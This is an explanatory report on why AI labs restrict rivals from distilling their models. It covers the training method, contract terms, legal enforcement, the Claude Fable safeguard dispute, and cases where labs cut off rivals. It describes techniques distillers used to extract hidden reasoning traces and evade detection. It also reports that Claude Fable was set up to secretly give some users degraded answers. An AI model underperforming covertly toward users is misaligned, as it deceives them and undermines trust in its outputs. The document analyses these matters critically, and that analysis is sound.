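# AI companies' restrictions on distillation by rivals: safety measure or market protection?

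## What is distillation, and how do AI companies restrict it?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Companies use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small one that does much of the same work for less money. It also lets a company learn from a model it does not own, since anyone with an account can question OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini and keep the replies. All three companies restrict competitors from doing this, both by contract and by technical means. They say they are keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading without safeguards, while critics say the companies are mainly protecting their market.

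### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer starts with a list of prompts, often many thousands, in an area where the student model is weak. The teacher model answers them, and the developer discards the bad answers. A script can compare a maths result with the known solution or run code against tests, and another model can score whatever a script cannot check. The student has usually already learned to predict text from a huge general collection. The developer trains it further on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer until it gives high probability to answers like the teacher's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the choice of prompts determines which skills the student learns.

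Distillation can work with a small number of examples. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). One of the documents was a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI for more queries.

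In that project the teacher wrote answers for the student to imitate. A student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning. Recent models write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The trace is often more useful for training than the answer because it shows the student how to reach the answer to a hard problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillers collect sets of prompt, answer and reasoning at scale. If the model's owner hides the trace, a distiller can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it down. This reconstruction may not match the working that led to the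 answer, but a student can still train on it.

The third use of a teacher is grading. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can grade arithmetic, but an essay or a research plan requires judgment, and a strong model with a written rubric can judge faster and more cheaply than people. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. The student can then learn from its own attempts and Claude's scores without training on any text Claude wrote. A distiller can also ask the grader to explain its scores, which the Frontier Model Forum notes reveals its criteria and how it finds errors.

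These uses overlap in practice, and it can be hard to say whether a given model counts as distilled. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, describes a hard case in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026). A team uses an OpenAI model to generate a first batch of data, then uses that data to train a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The tool produces a much larger dataset, on which the team trains a third model from scratch. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT, and leaves the question open.

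Distillation is also different from stealing a model. Someone who copies a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, has the complete model and can run it the same day. A distiller still needs its own model, the computing power to train it, and a training process that can use the teacher's outputs. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work but cannot take a model wholesale.

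### The 2015 method, and why a rival cannot use it

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who were working on image and speech recognition. Their student models learned from the probability the teacher model gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones, which a chatbot's customers never receive. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its chance of being a carrot. Such ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about how things resemble each other, and a plain label ("car") omits them.

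The difficulty is that these probabilities are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. Before a classifier outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's. Dividing both by a temperature $T$ larger than 1 flattens the two distributions:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

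Suppose the teacher is almost sure that a handwritten digit is a 2, and gives it one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At $T=20$ the weights of the three answers stand at roughly 1 to 0.50 to 0.35, and the student can now learn from the difference between the second and the third. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\Big)+\lambda\Big(-\log q^{(1)}_{y}\Big)$$

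The first term is small when the student's softened probabilities match the teacher's. The second term is ordinary training on the correct label $y$, where $q^{(1)}$ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. A low weight $\lambda$ on this second term works best. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion when the temperature changes.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a small one trained only on labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the big one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted a single number, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the big network gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

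A language model makes the same kind of calculation over tokens, which are words and word fragments. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A company distilling its own model can read all those probabilities, but a customer who gets only text sees only the token drawn. Without the teacher's probabilities $p_i$, the customer cannot compute the first term of the loss. That leaves $-\log q_y$, with the teacher's chosen token in place of the correct label, which is the same loss used to train a model on any text. The customer could estimate the probabilities by repeating each prompt, but this would take many more queries. So distillation between rivals is mostly a way to produce training data, and Toner describes today's practice in those terms. It can take many exchanges, which the company that owns the teacher can see. Anthropic counted more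 than 16 million in the three campaigns that it attributed to Chinese developers.

### Four kinds of restriction

No leading company objects to distillation itself. Toner told the Senate that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and Anthropic says that frontier labs, the companies working at or near the highest level of capability, "routinely distill their own models". OpenAI offers its customers tools for distilling its models, according to CNAS. The companies oppose adversarial distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) defines as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Anthropic also writes of "illicit distillation" and "distillation attacks". Lambert dislikes the phrase "distillation attacks", with some reason. The conduct that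 Anthropic complains of includes using false identities and tricks to get at hidden text. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, would call that jailbreaking or abuse, so that a technique much of the industry depends on does not sound criminal.

The oldest restriction is contractual. According to AsiaOne's summary, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do so unless the company gives permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so a rival that ignores these terms commits a breach of contract.

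Companies also close the accounts of customers they catch distilling their models, and refuse others from the start. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

The companies also typically hide a model's full reasoning trace and may instead show users a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. OpenAI calls the withheld text "protected reasoning" and says that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

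The last kind of restriction is technical. Companies use classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to look for signs of distillation in the traffic on their APIs (the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model). Such signs include thousands of near-identical prompts from accounts that seem to act together. Other measures change the response the customer receives. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable flag a request as distillation, a weaker model answers it and the user receives a notice, according to a company statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to sample the teacher's words so that its reasoning traces impair the training of any student that learns from them. On two sets of maths problems, students of the altered teacher did significantly worse than students of an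 ordinary one, although the two teachers were equally accurate.

All the technical measures have trouble telling distillers from legitimate users. A request for step-by-step reasoning about a chemistry problem looks the same whether it comes from a distiller or a chemistry student, and Toner expects many of the possible restrictions to flag legitimate work by mistake.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

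The safety argument for these restrictions depends on what a copy leaves behind, and for that it matters where a safeguard sits.

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights. During post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, they train it to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists refusal of dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the baseline measures for its models. Copies of the weights include these safeguards, though someone who has the weights can try to train them away.

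Other safeguards are system-level, which means they operate around the model and depend on the company's servers and staff. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate classifiers that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. OpenAI may block an output, send a prompt to a less capable model or refer the matter to staff for enforcement, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience*. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report ways round its defences and hires firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

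A student model cannot inherit a system-level safeguard, such as a filter on Anthropic's servers, because it learns only from the text that Claude produces. The student's developer has to build its own safeguards or go without. If the student is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, even a developer that builds filters cannot make users keep them on. The student may learn model-level safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, if the teacher's refusals are among its training examples. But a developer distilling coding skill has little reason to ask the teacher dangerous questions, and one that keeps only useful answers will discard any refusals. The Frontier Model Forum expects a model distilled for coding to gain the skill but learn "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training.

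In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", which is a prediction about what the technique transfers. By October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it was objecting that such models had in practice come out "without proportionally robust safeguards". This second claim is about how certain developers behave, and it is easier to defend. A model trained from scratch also has no safeguards until somebody adds them. Distillation is a special danger only if it gives capabilities to developers who guard them less well, or gives those developers capabilities sooner than they could have managed alone.

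### The safety case and the commercial case

In the strongest version of the safety argument, a frontier lab that builds a model able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon also builds safeguards against that use. Distillation copies the capability for a small part of the original cost, but not most of the safeguards. The result is an unguarded copy, a model that has gained a dangerous capability from another without comparable safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Anthropic adds that foreign labs can pass what they extract to military and surveillance agencies. Anything that makes copying slower or less effective would then delay the spread of these capabilities, even if it stops no one permanently.

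Companies have a commercial reason to restrict distillation even when a model has no dangerous capabilities. A company spends enormous sums on a model and earns them back by selling access. A rival that trains on the model's outputs, for the price of an ordinary subscription or API account, can skip much of the research and undercut the company with something similar. Google calls the practice intellectual property theft, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* puts the training costs that a copier might avoid in the billions. The contracts fit this explanation well, since they prohibit distillation for competing products, even by a careful rival with excellent safeguards. Toner observes that academics often distil the big companies' models and that the industry largely accepts it, so long as they are not making a commercial competitor.

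An AI company's executives may fear both a copy of their model without safeguards and a cheaper competitor. A ban on distillation addresses both fears, so looking for one real motive is unlikely to settle much. There is better evidence about what the restrictions achieve and whom they bind. Contract terms mostly constrain firms that American courts can reach, and according to Interconnects, Chinese developers are likely to continue distilling even if they face legal penalties. Hiding a model's reasoning traces keeps them from paying customers and outside safety researchers as well as rivals.

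## What do the terms of service forbid, and can they be enforced?

Anyone who opens an account with a large American AI company agrees not to use the company's models to compete with it. The table compares the wording in four contracts for business customers. It uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026. The wording of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, still listed the ban in May 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, are the newest. SpaceXSI is the new name of Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models.

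| Company | What customers may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Tools that classify or organise data, if the customer neither distributes nor sells them; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service |
| Anthropic | Use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
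| Google | Use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", or replicate any part of it | None in the clause |
| SpaceXSI | Use outputs to "train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | Whatever the customer's order form expressly permits |

OpenAI's clause concerns outputs, so a rival breaks it by training on the model's answers. Anthropic's and Google's clauses cover any use of the service. A rival's engineer who asked Claude to repair a training script would break Anthropic's terms even if the rival trained nothing on Claude's outputs. Anthropic has read its clause this way. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that when Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, it objected to OpenAI staff using Claude's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5.

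SpaceXSI's clause applies whether or not the customer competes with it. A shop that trained a spam filter on Grok's answers would need permission in its order form. An earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, instead barred products "similar to or competitive with" the company's own and any attempt to "distill model behavior".

The rule for individual users is less clear. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this treats any model a user develops or trains as a competing product. Anthropic may train its own models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but it promises business customers not to train on theirs.

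Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for jobs such as sentiment analysis, summarising or spotting anomalies, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". This does not quite fit with allowing sentiment analysis tools, because the usual way to build a sentiment classifier from Claude's answers is to use them as training targets.

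### How the bans changed

By 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, its terms barred customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). The later wording about "products and services" covers more each time OpenAI starts selling something new.

Google published a wider ban on the same day. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using its services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", whether or not the result was a competing product. By March 2024, the separate terms for the Gemini API barred only the development of models that compete with Google's developer services. In May 2024 Google added a ban on extracting or replicating the underlying models, and by April 2025 it had extended this to any component of the service, including the data.

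Two companies that publish their models' weights have loosened their rules. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, barred developers from using its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta dropped that ban a year later with Llama 3.1, but developers who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed a separate licence. The French developer Mistral removed a ban on training competing models from its API terms in December 2023, after users complained. xAI also published the weights of Grok 2, but its licence forbids using the model's outputs to train another general-purpose model.

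### Competition decides who is covered

Anthropic's help page gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that models trained on Claude's outputs "won't have our safety measures" and Anthropic cannot see how people use them. The second is that customers who train competing models are using Anthropic's investment to build "direct competitors to our service". The ban covers only competing models, although the first reason applies to any model trained on Claude's outputs.

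The ban therefore applies to rivals that are careful about safety but not to some careless developers that do not compete. For example, a firm building a tool to extract synthesis routes from chemistry papers could fit Anthropic's list of permitted uses, even if it let anyone use the tool. Anthropic's separate usage policy against harmful uses of Claude and OpenAI's ban on bypassing its safety measures would prohibit some of the worst cases. Neither rule requires a customer who trains a permitted model to give it safeguards.

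OpenAI's exception for classifiers has the same character. A customer may train a tool that sorts complaints by topic but may not sell it or pass it on, even though selling it would not make it more dangerous.

A clause written only for safety would be based on what the new model can do and how its developer controls it. It might let anyone train on answers about grammar or accounting but ban training on answers about exploiting software or growing pathogens. For general models above a stated level of capability, it could require the developer to test for dangerous skills and maintain safeguards comparable to the teacher model's. It would also need a rule for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Universities, start-ups and competitors would have to meet the same conditions, and any that did would get permission. Anthropic's contract already lets the company approve exceptions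 but gives no criteria for doing so.

There is a practical case for the existing wording, because competition is a rough proxy for danger. A model good enough to compete with Claude is probably general and capable, which makes it more worrying than a model that only sorts complaints. Anthropic can also recognise a competitor more easily than it can audit an unfamiliar company's safeguards. The proxy works worst for other frontier labs, which compete most directly with Anthropic and whose safeguards are among the best documented.

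### The dispute over Claude Fable

Anthropic tried to build part of its competition clause into Claude Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model on 9 June 2026, described a new safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

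According to the original passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved on his blog, Fable would still answer such requests, but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the prompt, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran ("steering vectors"), or by retraining a small part of the model. The company estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

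Anthropic gave a safety reason for the measures. It worried about speeding up other developers whose systems posed similar risks to its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also said that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break them. A heading in the same document calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

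Researchers objected at once, especially those who build open models. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. The Next Web (2026) reported that Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be announcing that "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that others feared for academics who test models, since they cannot measure a model that may be secretly underperforming.

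Within two days, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. It would now send flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user, and it would give developers using the API a reason for any refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could release the model sooner. People can probe a visible filter for gaps, it explained, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden filter could be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it kept the restriction, which Willison would have liked it to drop.

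Anthropic's contract comes close to barring outside researchers from using Claude to build open-weight models. Its help page prohibits training general-purpose chatbots on Claude's outputs, which would cover open-weight chatbots too, and it makes no exception for universities, charities or free models. The page classifies models by what they do, regardless of price, which weakens any argument that a free model is not a "competing product".

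The filter covers less than the contract forbids. The revised system card says that it targets frontier development and "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A separate classifier, visible from the start, covered distillation attempts. A researcher fine-tuning a small open model should therefore trigger neither, unless the training data came from Claude. In practice, the filters also caught harmless questions at first. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after its release and got the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

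Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, proposed giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards after checking who they were. Anthropic was already setting up similar access for vetted biologists. This would be closer to a safety rule than the competition clause is, though it would check the person asking, not the model they went on to build. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), thought Anthropic was entitled to refuse help with frontier models even if its reasons were partly competitive, and considered the concealment the serious mistake.

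### Enforcing the contract

The easiest way to enforce the terms is to close the account. Anthropic and SpaceXSI can both restrict access without going to court first. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the competition clause, and SpaceXSI may slow or block particular requests without notice.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford found that people often broke such terms, but that no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction. They suspected that the companies had good reason not to sue, because a court might not enforce the terms.

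The first weakness is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a customer generates a million answers and publishes them, and a rival that never accepted the terms trains on them. Hartford, a developer of open models, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that OpenAI gives customers ownership of their outputs, so its restrictions bind the customer but not others who obtain the data. Anthropic's terms partly address this by prohibiting customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competitor, so the customer who published the answers may be in breach. To take action against the rival, Anthropic would need another claim, for instance that the rival had induced the customer to break the contract.

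If the rival opened the accounts itself under false names, it did agree to the terms, but proving who it was is difficult. Even with that proof, the AI company may recover little for breach of contract. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A distiller that spent $2 million on Claude and saved $50 million in research would owe at most $2 million under that cap. California law, which governs these contracts for most customers, does not let a contract cap liability for deliberate wrongs such as fraud. But the state's supreme court made clear in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this protection does not extend to a pure breach of contract, so Anthropic would want to show fraud as well. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions, and lifts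 the cap on damages for wilful misconduct.

Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim might produce no public ruling on whether the ban is valid. Both can still ask a court to order the conduct stopped. Arbitration has an advantage against a Chinese developer because China has joined the New York Convention, under which its courts are supposed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Anthropic would still have to identify the developer and connect it to the accounts.

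Federal copyright law is another obstacle because it overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that copied public posts by X's users. X did not own the posts, and the judge would not let it use its terms to create a private copyright system. Henderson and Lemley think AI companies face a similar problem because they too are trying to control text they do not own.

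The companies would cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court upheld a licence that limited commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though nobody could hold copyright in the listings. The court reasoned that a contract affects only the parties to it, while copyright applies to everyone. This is probably the companies' best reply to the preemption argument, but it doesn't help them against the rival who downloaded the file without agreeing to the terms.

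### Copyright, trade secrets and competition law

The companies probably hold no copyright in their models' answers that they could enforce against that rival. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright in the United States. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result.

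Any copyright that did exist in outputs would generally belong to the customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all assign their rights in outputs to customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic include the words "if any". Anthropic makes the transfer subject to the customer's compliance with its terms, so if copyright did exist, Anthropic could argue that a distiller never became the owner.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the company suing did hold copyright. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because the two products competed, and Ross appealed. But people had written and edited those summaries, unlike a model's outputs. A distiller could also cite *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a different judge accepted Anthropic's argument that training a language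 model on books it had lawfully bought was fair use.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so an ordinary answer sent to a paying customer is unlikely to qualify. Anthropic's contract classifies outputs as the customer's confidential information. The federal statute also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

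The companies have a better argument about hidden reasoning traces, since they do try to keep those secret, and the statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The number of outputs a rival collects may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing the database behind them. A lab could compare its model to that database, but the analogy is imperfect because the bot copied part of Compulife's database, while a distiller gathers new text and trains a different model on it.

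At talks in July 2026, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where theft had occurred. Neither position settles whether an American court would find theft.

A distiller sued by an AI company could also challenge the ban as a restraint on competition. California law voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful business. But the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that, for contracts between companies, judges must weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits. Federal law applies a similar test to most contracts of this kind, and a monopolisation claim would be difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one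 another. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to do worse in court than rules against harmful use.

Safety might be a weak defence if an AI company's terms are challenged under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that as a reason to suppress competition. Courts have been more receptive to the argument that a restraint stops rivals from free-riding on someone else's investment, so the company would do better to rely on the commercial reason for its terms.

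## What happened when labs cut off their rivals?

AI companies that object to how a rival uses their models have closed the rival's accounts instead of suing. Several of these cutoffs became public between 2023 and 2025. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was the only one of these customers accused of having already distilled the model.

### ByteDance and Project Seed

On 15 December 2023, Alex Heath of The Verge reported that ByteDance was secretly using OpenAI's technology to build a competing large language model, in an effort called Project Seed. According to internal documents Heath had seen, the team relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of the work, both to train the model and to evaluate it. Employees regularly hit the API's usage limit. On the company's internal chat system, staff discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization", which suggests they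 did not believe they were within OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal" but said the company would investigate. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to ensure it adheres to terms of use*, if OpenAI found violations, it would either ask ByteDance to change its practices or close the account for good.

ByteDance admitted that it had used GPT-generated data to "annotate the model" but said it had removed that data around the middle of 2023, according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023). Annotation usually means labelling or scoring training examples, and it counts as distillation if the student model then learns from the labels. Jiang's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, in the South China Morning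 Post, quoted a fuller defence from the company. ByteDance said a small group of engineers had used the API on an experimental model that it never meant to launch, and that they stopped in April 2023, when it introduced a procedure for complying with OpenAI's terms. It said its engineers still used OpenAI's models "to a very limited extent" for testing, such as scoring benchmarks.

ByteDance said it had followed OpenAI's terms throughout, but this is hard to accept for the early months, since OpenAI's ban on training competing models was in force by March 2023. ByteDance's best argument is that an experiment nobody planned to release was not a competing model, but this fails if the experiment was an early stage of Project Seed, as Heath's documents suggest.

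OpenAI's word "minimal" also seems to conflict with employees hitting their usage limits. TechNode reported that ByteDance got most of its access through Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. That likely explains the conflict, since Felix may have been describing only the smaller account that ByteDance held with OpenAI directly.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced what its investigation found. The suspension did not end ByteDance's access to the models. By March 2024, three months later, TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for them, according to The Information's *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft's Booming AI Business*. This was almost a quarter of what Microsoft earned from reselling OpenAI's models. ByteDance also used GPT in products it sold outside China, so the payments are not evidence of distillation.

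In the summer of 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from its API. The Information reported that July that Chinese businesses could still get the models through Azure. Two years later, ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. It had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models*, 2026).

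In November 2026 ByteDance was discussing spending roughly $500 million more with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models. The talks angered OpenAI, which had been complaining to Microsoft that Chinese firms were distilling its models, according to ChinaTechNews's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). The complaint, as reported, did not accuse ByteDance itself. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which focuses on competition with China, asked Microsoft for a briefing. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, said a Pentagon contractor should not "arm" ByteDance with advanced technology.

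The 2023 suspension could have prevented only a small competitive gain. ByteDance said it had already stopped training on GPT's outputs, and its main source of access, Microsoft, stayed open. A copy without safeguards was less of a danger, because the models of the time had few dangerous capabilities to pass on. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone in helping people plan a biological attack. ByteDance also ran its chatbot, Doubao, on its own servers, where it could filter requests and answers. Even if the models had been more dangerous, suspending one account would have achieved little without Microsoft's cooperation.

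### Windsurf and its reported buyer

Windsurf makes a coding assistant that lets programmers choose between models from several companies. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity for Claude 3.x models that Windsurf bought from it directly. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given "less than five days of notice", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

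Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at a TechCrunch event that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Zeff (2025), in *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, also reports that Kaplan wanted to serve customers who would be "sustainably" working with Anthropic in the future. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* mentions his other reason, a shortage of computing power. Anthropic was waiting for new capacity from Amazon and had to decide whom to serve first.

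Neither reason concerned distillation or safety. Distillation was a possible risk, because a coding assistant handles many of Claude's answers to real programming problems. As Windsurf's owner, OpenAI might have obtained some of those answers and trained on them. But Kaplan did not raise this risk, and Windsurf's customers had their own privacy claims over their code.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and several colleagues, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again. Devin and Windsurf both compete with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a competitor, though it had objected to supplying OpenAI.

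The harm at stake was therefore that OpenAI, a competitor, would acquire a coding product that ran partly on Claude, along with whatever it could learn from running it. The cutoff did nothing to prevent copies of Claude without its safeguards, since Windsurf's customers could get the same answers from Claude through other services.

### OpenAI loses its access to Claude

Anthropic stopped selling Claude to OpenAI itself a few weeks later. Wired first reported this on 1 August 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, according to The American Bazaar. Wired reported that the safety prompts covered subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, and that OpenAI used the results to adjust its models where necessary.

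Anthropic complained about OpenAI's use of Claude Code, not about distillation. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using the tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The competition clause in those terms covers more than training.

Nobody publicly accused OpenAI of distilling Claude. If OpenAI gave Claude and GPT-5 the same thousand programming problems and counted how many each solved, it would learn where its model was behind, but GPT-5 would not change. This would be distillation only if OpenAI then trained GPT-5 on Claude's solutions or scores, and none of the reports describe that. Adjusting a model after a comparison falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI would learn something from Claude without training on Claude's text. For example, OpenAI might see that Claude handled questions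 about self-harm better and write its own training examples to catch up.

OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was "industry standard" and helped it improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Those purposes cover most of what OpenAI said it had been doing, which suggests the real disagreement was over engineers using Claude Code in their daily work. Anthropic did not explain publicly how it would separate permitted comparisons from forbidden ones. Wired asked how the cutoff would affect OpenAI's safety testing and got no answer.

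ByteDance, too, said in 2023 that its remaining use of GPT was for benchmarking, but OpenAI suspended its account. The cases differ because ByteDance had already admitted to training on GPT's outputs, while OpenAI made no such admission about Claude.

Cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude could have kept a competitor from gaining an advantage, but probably only a small one, because engineers who lose a good coding tool work more slowly only for a while, and GPT-5 was almost finished. The cutoff also offered little protection against a copy of Claude without safeguards. OpenAI had its own staff and systems for preventing misuse, and it did not need Claude to build a model with dangerous skills.

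### The safety tests the two companies ran on each other

On 27 August 2025, less than four weeks after the cutoff became public, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests on each other's models. They had run the tests in June and early July, while OpenAI still had its ordinary access to Claude. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some of its system-level safeguards, so that testers could see how the models behaved with fewer external filters blocking their answers.

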